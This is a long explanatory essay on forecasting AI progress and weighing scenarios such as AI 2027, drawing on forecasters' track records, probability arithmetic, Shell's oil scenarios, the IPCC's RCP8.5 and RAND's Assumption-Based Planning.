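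Todd's account of his own mistakes points to a shared premise. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the old one. The faster trend continued. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a test. If a score keeps doubling, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a test can look almost impossible for a long time before scores rise quickly. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

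If other forecasters also expected a return to the slower trend, that would explain why they missed in the same direction on maths, programming and time horizons, and it would make these misses weaker evidence than they seem. The same AI models produced most of the results in the table, so one misjudgment of their pace would cause several errors. If the errors on four of these quantities had a correlation of 0.8, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent errors. Todd's results are strong evidence that forecasters misjudged the recent pace of AI, but much weaker evidence that they will always underestimate it.

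Not all forecasters shared this premise, however, and some evidently did expect the fast trend, at least for a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey that asked for benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were also close on most of the other benchmarks, but were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

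A slow trend doesn't explain everything either. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. That premise is separate from the pace of progress, and it was wrong too. Experts had disagreed about whether AI would solve such problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less.

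Most of that panel's forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The leaders profit from excitement about AI, but they had also seen models that nobody outside their companies had, so the agreement between experts, superforecasters and the public wasn't a good reason to ignore them. Even after discounting the leaders' dates for exaggeration, a reader would have learned more from them than from another panel reading the same public benchmarks. The leaders may still be wrong about superintelligence, which their recent record on shorter-term predictions can't test.

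Forecasters could still get the premise wrong in the other direction. Todd now thinks he put too little weight on the faster trend, and other forecasters have also been moving their dates earlier. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of time horizons that already looked clearly too conservative by early March. The more forecasters respond to misses like this by adopting the faster trend, the more likely their dates are to all be too early if that trend ends.

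## How much credence should a detailed scenario get?

Since agreement among forecasters settles so little, readers must judge for themselves how much credence to give a scenario like AI 2027. People who argue about how likely it is often have different claims in mind. A critic who calls AI 2027 almost certainly false and a supporter who calls it quite likely can both be right if the critic means the story as written and the supporter means a fast takeoff in the next few years.

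### The exact story, its class and its keystones

A reader can assign credence to a scenario's exact story, to the class of stories that share its keystone assumptions, or to each keystone assumption on its own. In AI 2027, the exact story includes the February theft, the leaked memo and the 6–4 vote. The class includes every story in which the same keystones hold, regardless of who steals what or how the committee votes.

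A keystone assumption, the class of scenarios built on it, and one detailed story from that class can deserve very different credences. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 70% chance that AIs that master coding soon master the rest of research, and a 40% chance that, if so, superintelligence quickly follows. The class of scenarios in which both happen then has a probability of 28%. If a story in that class also contains ten independent details, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 0.28 × 0.5^10, or about 0.03%. People who agree on all these numbers could still give 70%, 28% or 0.03% as their credence in "the scenario", depending on whether they mean the assumption, the class or the story.

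A tiny credence in the exact story is therefore no criticism of it, because any equally detailed story would get one too.

A wrong detail rules out the exact scenario but is weak evidence against the class of scenarios that share its keystones. Suppose a detail has a 50% chance of happening if the keystones hold and a 30% chance if they don't. If it doesn't happen, the probability of the class falls from 28% to 22%. If the detail is equally likely either way, as the choice of Slack or Teams for coding agents probably is, the probability of the class doesn't change.

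Evidence against a keystone lowers credence much more. A study might find, for example, that research output hardly grows unless the supply of chips grows too. If that result is 10% likely when automated research leads quickly to superintelligence and 80% likely when it doesn't, credence in that keystone falls from 40% to 8%, and credence in the class falls from 28% to about 5%.

Failed details can add up, however, and five separate failures like the one above would lower the probability of the class to about 7%. A critic's long list of errors matters if the details were more likely in a world where the keystones hold, but twenty mistakes about product names are almost no evidence against the keystones.

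It isn't always obvious which claims are details. In December 2025, when the AI Futures Project released its new model, Kokotajlo still expected "basically the same sequence of events" as in AI 2027, perhaps a year or two later. He listed some minor differences, including that no company would have as large a lead as OpenBrain. The size of the lead matters little to the date of superintelligence, but it is close to a keystone for predictions about survival. In his reply to Buterin, Kokotajlo argued that nobody could defend themselves because the leader would be too far ahead.

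### The chance that the argument is wrong

Credence in a class of stories usually comes from an argument or a model, either of which may be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. The three Oxford researchers were examining safety reports on particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion a year. Ord and colleagues pointed out that such a figure is only the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is sound. The overall chance is

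P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

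Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The accelerator analysis had about 30 steps, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. One accelerator had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but we could only have observed a planet that survived.

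Flaws can be errors of theory, modelling or calculation. The model behind AI 2027 had at least two of these. The bug in its code was an error of calculation, and the unnoticed assumption that software progress never gets harder was an error of modelling.

The same formula works for a forecast. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of superintelligence by a certain date, a reader trusts the model at 60%, and the reader's alternative view gives 30%. The result is

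0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

Two-thirds of that 18% comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. This correction matters here because nobody should assume that a model of future AI research has only a tiny chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues had in mind arguments with such a tiny chance when they thought the correction would rarely matter for moderate probabilities, and might only change 10% to 10.001%.

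The correction raises very low estimates, because almost any alternative is higher, but it can lower moderate or high ones. If the model had given 80%, the same reader would end up at 60%. The alternative view also matters as much as the degree of trust. In the 10% case, changing the trust to 40% gives 22%, and changing it to 80% gives 14%. Changing the alternative to 50% gives 26%, and changing it to 10% gives 10%. Choosing the alternative therefore probably deserves about as much care as checking the model.

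Readers should also trust a model less when it predicts badly. In November, METR's estimate implied a speed-up that the AI Futures Model's most aggressive settings had given a probability of under 4%, but Lifland and colleagues kept the model. A reader who had put 60% credence in the model and 40% in an alternative that gave this speed-up a 20% chance should have lowered their credence in the model to about 23%. The drop would be smaller if METR's estimate were too high.

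### How Lifland adjusted his forecast

Forecasters often make such a correction by judgement, without the formula. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameter values gave a median of late 2030 for Automated Coder, but he published a median of mid-2032. His main reasons were that the model probably had undiscovered limitations and mistakes, and that a shortage of training data might slow progress. The model leaves out such a shortage because it assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. He also moved the 90th percentile, the date by which he gave Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving, from 2062 to 2085.

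He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when two versions of the AI 2027 model forecast a superhuman coder in 2027 and 2028 but his own forecast was 2030. In a comment on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he explained that he had put some weight on "the model being confused". Critics later found errors in that model, which encouraged him to adjust again, though he gave unknown mistakes less weight the second time because the new model was better tested.

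Lifland adjusted the speed of takeoff in the opposite direction, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years of Automated Coder from 43% to 60%. He did this mainly because the model leaves out AIs that design and build hardware, and research that needs fewer chips. He thought unknown mistakes were also a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but that these known omissions outweighed them.

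Later evidence suggests that he moved the Automated Coder date the wrong way. He now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which by the group's definition could also do an Automated Coder's job. A 2027 arrival would still fall within his published range, whose 10th percentile was mid-2027, so the forecast wasn't necessarily bad. But the change does show that unknown errors can make a forecast too late as well as too early. Todd likewise scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had expected too little progress.

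Kokotajlo instead kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. That seems the better response for a forecaster who suspects a mistake but doesn't know its direction. The data shortage gave Lifland a specific reason to expect delay, though, so he had some grounds for moving the median too.

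### Delays that come together

A model's range of dates can also be too narrow because of how its builder samples the parameters. Models of this kind draw a value for each parameter from a plausible range, calculate a date, and repeat this many times. The simpler model that Kwa built at METR draws each value independently, so a pessimistic value for one parameter doesn't make a pessimistic value for another more likely. If the errors in the parameter estimates share a cause, the simulations will combine several pessimistic values too rarely.

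If two delays each have a standard deviation of one year, the standard deviation of their total is √(1 + 1 + 2*r*) years, where *r* is the correlation between them. The table also shows the chance that the total is more than three years longer than expected, if the delays follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between the delays | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of three extra years |
|---|---|---|
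| −0.5 (one tends to be short when the other is long) | 1.0 years | 0.1% |
| 0 (independent) | 1.4 years | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 4.2% |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 2.0 years | 6.7% |

The expected total is the same in every row, so a forecaster who wrongly assumes independence can get the central date right and still underestimate the probability of a long delay by a factor of four.

In Kwa's model, a date after 2036 requires two parameters to both be high: the difficulty of finding new ideas and the amount of progress needed to automate more tasks. If each had a 10% chance of being high, both would be high 1% of the time if they were independent, and 10% of the time if they always went together. They might well both be high if AI research is harder than people think.

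However, the errors might also go in opposite directions. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties. If researchers overstate how fast software efficiency is growing, AIs will seem to need a larger gain in efficiency to automate the next share of tasks, while each doubling of efficiency will seem easier to achieve than it is. One estimate would be too high and the other too low, so the errors would partly cancel and independent sampling would make the range too wide. A modeller therefore has to ask what could make both estimates wrong, as the AI Futures Project did when it linked progress in coding to progress in research taste.

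### A procedure for setting credence

A reader can turn all this into a credence in five steps.

1. Name the keystones.
2. Give each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold.
3. Describe the world if each keystone fails, including the world in which it was too cautious.
4. Keep some probability for possibilities that nobody has described.
5. When news arrives, decide which keystone it bears on, change that probability, and only then recalculate the rest.

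The table applies these steps to the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028, using the 70% and 40% from earlier and a remainder of 10%. It splits the 40% into a 30% chance that superintelligence takes about a year, as in AI 2027, and a 10% chance that it takes weeks. All the numbers are invented.

| World | Credence | Superintelligence by the end of 2028 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
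| AIs automate research, and superintelligence takes about a year | 19% | 65% | 12% |
| AIs automate research, and superintelligence takes weeks | 6% | 85% | 5% |
| AIs automate research, but a lack of chips or outside data holds them back | 38% | 10% | 4% |
| AIs automate coding, but people still lead research for years | 27% | 3% | 1% |
| Something nobody described | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The total is 24%. The remainder adds little to it, but without it, any strange evidence would have to count in favour of a world already on the list. Models need a remainder too. Kwa's model, for example, leaves out the chance that AI progress stalls or that people deliberately slow it, and a reader's credence has to include both.

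Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's assessment of Anthropic covered the automation of AI research but not the last step, whether automated research leads to superintelligence. People who expect a long wait usually doubt that step, for instance because they think AIs will need data from fields outside AI research. In the example, evidence that raises the chance of automated research from 70% to 90% raises the total from 24% to 30%. If a reader also took that evidence to raise the chance that superintelligence quickly follows, from 40% to 70%, the total would reach 44%. Davidson's reading of METR's results supports raising the chance of the last step, but by much less.

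Tadepalli also doubts that the evidence for automated research is as strong as it looks. METR discounted faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the faster progress, but it didn't rule out extra chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling those chips relative to their trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no further help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more chips, so the extra chips probably explain some of the faster progress.

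### Are the keystone probabilities just guesses?

The 70% and the 40% are guesses, and doing arithmetic with them can make them look more reliable than they are. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, argues that the shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that rough expert judgement is all anyone has when a choice can't wait. That justifies using guesses, but they may still be inaccurate.

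Changing each guess shows how much it matters. If the chance that superintelligence quickly follows automated research is 20% instead of 40%, the total falls from 24% to 17%, and at 60% it rises to 32%. Varying the 20% in the last row from zero to 50% only moves the total from 22% to 27%. A reasonable estimate is therefore roughly between 15% and a third, and further research should go into the link between automated research and superintelligence.

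Some guesses can also be checked by working out what else they imply. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said that AI made them 12 times as fast, and Tadepalli had earlier used a 7-times speed-up to explain METR's result. Tadepalli later calculated that, with a 7-times speed-up, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power, which Tadepalli calculated implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That is probably too low, because OpenAI's researchers were comparing newer models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. The gap is still a good reason to distrust the polls, and few people would have noticed it by asking whether 7 sounded plausible.

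Other checks are harder to make. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk estimate on smaller, more common events of the same kind, and having other people repeat the work independently. Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026 but thought it probably wasn't feasible, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team estimate the risk and another attack the estimate. A reader working alone can do something similar by writing down the keystone probabilities before calculating the total, since it is easy to adjust a guess after seeing how it affects the answer.

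## Should scenarios carry probabilities at all?

Many professional scenario planners refuse to give keystone assumptions probabilities. They write several stories about the future and deliberately leave out how likely each one is. Much of their tradition comes from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which used scenarios to prepare for the 1973 oil crisis.

### Shell before the oil shock

In 1965 Shell adopted a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that growth would continue. A company study of the year 2000 then concluded that it could not, so Shell asked a dozen of its businesses to try looking 15 years ahead. In 1970 the economist Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Shell's French company built four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would open up its oil market or keep favouring national companies.

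This is the two-axis method, which is still one of the most popular ways to build scenarios. The planner picks two important uncertainties, gives each two possible outcomes, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. But Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, counts the French grid as a failure because it combined uncertainties that were already obvious and gave managers only simplistic strategies that contradicted one another. Shell's top managers couldn't use a similar worldwide set of scenarios to make decisions either.

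Wack came to think that planners should first separate predetermined elements from critical uncertainties. A predetermined element is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet appeared. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows about it can expect a flood at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that.

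Wack's team looked for the predetermined elements in the oil market by studying the producing countries one by one. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would gain more from raising prices than from pumping faster. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend all the money it would earn. The team concluded that no country had both ample reserves and a good use for the income from depleting them. A shortage was therefore coming, but its timing, the size of the price rise and governments' reactions were uncertain.

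In September 1972 the team showed top managers six scenarios. Three included an oil supply disruption in about 1975. The other three assumed there would be enough oil, and the team included them mainly to show how much would have to go right. One of these, which the planners called the "three-miracles" scenario, needed oil companies to make huge finds in every region at once, producers to use up their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident to interrupt a system with no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region about a 30% chance of yielding enough. With four independent regions, the chance that all would do so is 0.3^4, or 0.8%.

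Shell's planners therefore used judgements of probability to build their scenarios, even though they put no percentages on the finished ones. Calling something predetermined means giving it a probability close to 100%. By 1973 the planners had dropped the three optimistic scenarios, and all their main ones included the disruption.

The Arab oil embargo began that October. In a history of its scenarios, Shell (2013) wrote that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst". Wack says more modestly that Shell foresaw the crisis but not its timing, and that no more than a third of its critical decision centres had really acted on the 1972 scenarios. Both accounts come from people with reason to be proud of the work, and one success can't show how often the method succeeds.

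Wack rejected forecasts because they are right often enough that managers learn to trust them, and then they fail when the world changes and managers need them most. They tend to assume that tomorrow will be like today. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Shell's kind of planning "has never really been about predicting the future" (Harvard Business Review, 2013). Wack wanted scenarios to change how managers understood the oil business, and a most likely case would have let them carry on as before.

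### Arguments about leaving probabilities out

Planners outside Shell have given other reasons for refusing to assign probabilities to scenarios. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review for the US Climate Change Science Program, covers four of them.

The first objection to probabilities is that scenarios have vague boundaries. If a scenario has "high" economic growth and "weak" global cooperation, it is hard to say which futures a 20% probability would cover. The reviewers answered that developers who can't justify a number can still say that one scenario is more likely than another.

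The second reason is that a published probability may change what people do, and so make itself true or false. But a story about an AI race could encourage governments to race, or frighten them into a treaty, even without a percentage attached.

Some planners also think users should judge the probabilities themselves. This suited Shell, where Wack's team could spend hours with a few well-informed managers. It suits public scenarios much less, because most readers know less than the developers.

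Demographers and economists routinely publish probabilities for population and growth, and a forecaster who knows little can give a wider range. This weakens the last reason for leaving probabilities out of scenarios, which is that human affairs are too unpredictable.

The reviewers also pointed out that developers who leave out probabilities still judge likelihood, because they include only scenarios they think are likely enough to be worth everyone's time.

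In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith made a stronger objection. Projections of energy use and emissions had been systematically overconfident, and they argued that detailed storylines were likely to make this worse. Each added detail makes a story seem more probable to most people, which is the conjunction fallacy that Tversky and Kahneman found. Added detail also makes it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome.

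These two errors can occur together. Suppose an outcome could come about by six mutually exclusive routes, each with a 5% chance, so the outcome has a 30% chance. A reader who sees one route described in vivid detail might give it 15% and, unable to think of any others, give the outcome 15% too. That estimate is three times too high for the route and half what it should be for the outcome.

A detailed scenario need not be hopelessly unlikely. The reviewers for the Climate Change Science Program noted that if a few deep uncertainties determine most of the rest, the other details make the scenario only slightly less likely. Readers can also treat a scenario as standing for all the futures that resemble it more than any other scenario in the set. Both defences work only if the developers found the right keystones, and the reviewers admitted that there is often no way to test this.

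### Forty "equally sound" futures

The best-known argument over scenario probabilities concerns climate change. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Its modellers started from storylines, as Shell had. They highlighted six scenarios as "equally sound" but said this did not mean equally likely. Carbon emissions in 2100 were about 5 billion tonnes in one of the six and 30 billion in another.

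In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued for probabilities because people have to assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Two of the IPCC's scenario modellers, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied in *Nature* two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

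The IPCC (2007) later summarised the two positions. Schneider's side thought that if experts did not supply probabilities, decision makers would make up their own, without the techniques experts use to control bias. The other side thought that climate change involves deep uncertainty, meaning that people don't know or can't agree on the right models, the probabilities or how the parts interact, so experts' probabilities would misrepresent how little anyone knows.

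Lempert, Nakicenovic and two colleagues warned in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004) that people tend to treat any probability distribution as a fact about the world. They also thought politicians would believe whichever experts' numbers fitted their existing values. The paper recommends looking for policies that do tolerably well in many futures, rather than asking which future is most likely.

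As Schneider predicted, many researchers who needed probabilities invented them, according to the Climate Change Science Program's review. They counted scenarios or treated every value in the range as equally likely. Neither method makes sense. The modellers chose how many high-emissions scenarios to write, so having 10 of them out of 40 doesn't mean that high emissions have a 25% chance.

The reviewers concluded that the case for probabilities was strongest when a scenario's main output is one number, and weakest for rich stories. The IPCC's scenarios began as stories, but researchers mostly used the emissions figures and ignored the rest. The reviewers suggested that developers who publish such figures may have a responsibility to say more about how likely those figures are.

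### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The next generation of climate scenarios came out in 2011, again without probabilities. RCP8.5 had the highest emissions of the set. The 8.5 is the extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100, in watts per square metre. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions would triple by then and coal use would grow fivefold.

Coal was the keystone assumption in RCP8.5, which even has people turning it into vehicle fuel when oil runs short. Energy modellers chose the scenario as a worst case, at around the 90th percentile of the published scenarios that assumed no climate policy. But many researchers and commentators came to describe it as "business as usual", the future to expect if nobody acted. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame this on a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who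 built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

Energy modellers then turned the premise about coal into emissions, climate modellers turned the emissions into temperatures and rainfall, and other researchers used the results to estimate effects on societies and ecosystems. Researchers studying harvests, floods and deaths from heat might use different data and methods and still all depend on the same premise about coal. Their agreement could not have revealed the problem, because a study of harvests would not normally check coal use.

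The chain was also slow. RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, kept the very high emissions and was one of four scenarios that climate modellers ran first in the next round. Producing the emissions data and running the climate models for that round took from 2015 to 2020, and researchers could start studying the impacts only after that. By then, coal use had levelled off and clean energy had become much cheaper.

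People had questioned the premise early on. Pielke's *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026) credits Jesse Ausubel with observing in 1995 that carbon released per unit of energy had been falling since 1900. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi asked whether the world had enough recoverable coal. Hausfather and Peters wrote in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), pointing out that a newspaper article dismissive of rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather.

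In April 2026 the modellers who design the scenarios for the IPCC's next report dropped the very high emissions pathway. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) called emissions that high "implausible", given the falling cost of renewables, new climate policies and recent trends.

| Scenario | Warming by 2100, central estimate |
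|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | About 4.5°C |
| Average of the published scenarios with no new climate policy | About 3.5°C |
| New "high" scenario, in which governments roll back climate policies | About 3.3°C |
| New "medium" scenario, which continues current policies | About 2.8°C |

Using the wrong baseline also distorts the measure of progress. Someone who takes RCP8.5 as business as usual would say the world has avoided 1.7°C of warming, the gap between the first and last rows. Hausfather and colleagues think the average of the no-policy scenarios is a fairer comparison, which gives 0.7°C.

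RCP8.5 still has a reasonable defence. In 2011, emissions had risen 30% in a decade, clean energy was expensive and hardly anyone drove an electric car. Hausfather and colleagues doubt that a tripling of emissions was ever very plausible, but think a doubling was possible. A worst case is also useful for testing whether a sea wall or power grid would cope, as long as nobody mistakes it for the expected case.

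Much of the research also remains useful, such as studies of what 4°C would do to harvests, although 4°C by 2100 is now less likely. Morgan and Keith's point about other routes to the same outcome applies here, because the world could also warm that much without the coal if the climate is more sensitive to greenhouse gases than scientists' central estimate. Under the new high scenario, the likely range extends to 4.4°C, and even the medium scenario has about a 2% chance of reaching 4°C. The Dutch environment agency's *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026) therefore advises planners in the Netherlands to keep using the existing upper limit of their national climate scenarios.

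Probabilities help only if a scenario's developers keep repeating them. A stated probability would probably have made RCP8.5 harder to mistake for business as usual, since it's awkward to use that label for a scenario whose developers give it a 5% chance. But RCP8.5 was described as a 90th-percentile scenario from the start, and that description got lost as the scenario passed between fields. Many readers of AI 2027 likewise took a fast scenario for the expected one, even though its authors had published later median dates. In *Fool Us Once* (2026), Pielke, a persistent critic of RCP8.5, says that its misuse grew because nobody corrected the early mistakes.

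The new climate scenarios don't carry probabilities either. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that calculating probabilities would take subjective judgements that the field doesn't share. But they do say that all seven scenarios have a non-negligible likelihood and that they expect the extreme ones to be less likely than the middle ones, which is much more informative than calling the scenarios "equally sound".

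### What AI scenarios leave out

*AI 2027* offers one path with two endings as a prediction, with probabilities published alongside it. The Centre for Future Generations takes the opposite side of this dispute in *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios, each with two endings, and no probabilities.

The five scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or progress levels off, and in whether development is concentrated in one dominant organisation or spread among several. In Plateau, good data runs short and AI ends up doing useful but narrow jobs. In Big AI, a few companies sell capable agents and gain great power. The others are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

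These two variables come from a larger grid. The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could shape AI's future and kept nine it considered important to policy and as independent of one another as possible. Each could be true or false, which gives 2^9, or 512, combinations. The team threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. It thought about adding likelihoods but left them out because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously.

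Readers of the finished set can't tell why a future is missing. For example, the team left out the possibility that anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. That choice is sensible for a planning exercise, but readers who judge likelihood by counting scenarios, as researchers did with the IPCC's, would conclude that open models are more dangerous than the team believes.

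Looking for independent factors also pushes shared causes into the background. The team classed a global economic crisis, a chip shortage and a Chinese move against Taiwan as "upstream" factors and left them out of the nine. Some of them still appear in the stories, and one ending includes an invasion of Taiwan. But each upstream factor could change several of the nine at once, so a reader looking for keystones needs to see them.

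Without probabilities, forecasters also have no good way to update a set of scenarios when news arrives. In Plateau, progress levels off further in late 2026, as good data and investment dry up. METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before is strong evidence against that story, at least on its original dates. If Plateau had started at 25%, its authors could now lower that figure. Instead, it remains one of five scenarios, and a new reader may give it the same weight as the rest. Developers can drop a scenario that has stopped being plausible, but climate modellers took 15 years to do this with RCP8.5's emissions.

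AI 2027's format has the opposite weakness. It allows the dates to be updated, which happens every few months, but it shows no future in which a keystone assumption fails, because both endings follow the same fast takeoff.

A set of scenarios can share premises too, and they are easy to miss because nothing in the set contradicts them.

| Scenarios | A premise they all share |
|---|---|
| Shell's main scenarios of 1973 | Oil producers will hold back supply and prices will jump |
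| The IPCC's new climate scenarios | Climate change itself does no damage that would alter emissions |
| AI 2027's two endings | Automated research leads to superintelligence within about a year |
| CFG's five scenarios | The US and China don't both launch huge national AI projects unless AI can automate AI research |

The climate modellers openly leave the damage from warming out of their scenarios because other researchers add it afterwards. They say this matters most in the high scenario, where severe warming might harm economies enough to reduce emissions. That scenario may therefore be less plausible than it looks.

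CFG's premise is more debatable. The team reasoned that governments would not treat AI as a top security priority unless AI was speeding up its own development. But governments might start a race because they wrongly believe a breakthrough is close. None of the five scenarios would prepare a policymaker for an expensive race towards a breakthrough that never comes.

CFG and AI 2027 also share some people and figures. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's 20 experts, and CFG used AI 2027's projections of computing power as a benchmark for its own. In all five CFG scenarios, computing power for the largest training runs initially grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year, compared with 3.4 in AI 2027. If investors had lost patience in 2025, even Plateau would have been too optimistic about chips at first. So a policymaker who finds that a plan works in both AI 2027 and CFG's scenarios has learned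 less than the number of scenarios suggests.

Suppose four scenarios share a premise that has a 70% chance of being true, and they cover every possibility if it is. A reader who treats the set as complete might give each scenario 25%. Their probabilities should average 17.5%, and there is a 30% chance that none of them happens. Writing four more scenarios on the same premise would not reduce that 30%.

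This suggests attaching probabilities to premises and dates, where the objections to doing so are weakest. "AI research speeds up at least threefold by 2028" is precise enough for a forecaster to assign it a probability and for others to check it later. The scenarios themselves don't need probabilities if their writers list the premises that all the scenarios share and estimate how likely each premise is to be wrong.

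Wack's team found another way to deal with a shared premise. It had decided that an oil crisis was certain, but it also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis came five or 15 years late. The planners believed neither scenario, but used both to work out how much Shell would regret its preparations if the crisis failed to arrive on time.

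## How should a planner act when one assumption may sink the plan?

Shell gave its phantom scenarios some planning weight because being wrong about the date of the oil crisis would have been expensive. A planner has to consider how likely a scenario is, how much is at stake, how much preparation would help and how long that preparation would take. Preparation time matters because a planner who can respond quickly can wait until the scenario has begun.

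A rough way to combine these is to multiply the chance of the scenario by the loss it would cause and by the share of that loss the planner would prevent by starting now instead of waiting. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Credence | Loss | Share prevented by starting now | Value of starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research takes off and reaches superintelligence within a year | 10% | 1,000 | 5% | 5 |
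| Criminals use AI to shut down hospitals and power grids | 40% | 100 | 20% | 8 |
| AI gradually replaces office jobs | 60% | 100 | 2% | 1.2 |

The job losses are the most likely, and the takeoff has the largest expected loss (10% of 1,000, or 100). But the hacking deserves the most weight, because hospitals know roughly how to protect their computers and need years to do it.

Changing one guess can reorder the list. The table puts the benefit of preparing early for job losses at only 2%, because governments can retrain people after jobs start to disappear. But Sarma and colleagues warn in their review for RAND that retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. If that raises the 2% to 10%, starting now is worth 6, and preparing for job losses ranks above preparing for the takeoff. People argue far more about the credences than about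 how much early preparation would help, though both affect the answer equally.

### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that the Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which are a poor guide when the future is very uncertain. The five-step method starts by identifying the assumptions behind an existing plan.

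1. List the plan's assumptions, including the unstated ones.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan would have to change a lot if they were false, and vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them false within the planning period.
3. Define signposts, observable events that show whether an assumption is failing or holding.
4. Define shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to turn out the way the planner wants.
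5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the planner in case the assumption fails anyway.

Shaping and hedging are easy to confuse. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of someone who plans to drive an unreliable car to a first date. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour in advance to lend another car is a hedge.

In a study for the Army, Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated, in a draft of its future fighting doctrine. The doctrine assumed that the Army would fight alongside allies, but this wasn't load-bearing, because the Army would operate in much the same way without them. The doctrine also assumed, without stating it, that America's long-range weapons would work. This assumption was load-bearing, because the doctrine would be in serious trouble if an enemy could defeat those weapons.

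To find out which assumptions were vulnerable, the team asked 16 people at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had slept for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job was. The exercise made it hard to extrapolate from the news. Their questions, such as whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield, showed what they thought might change.

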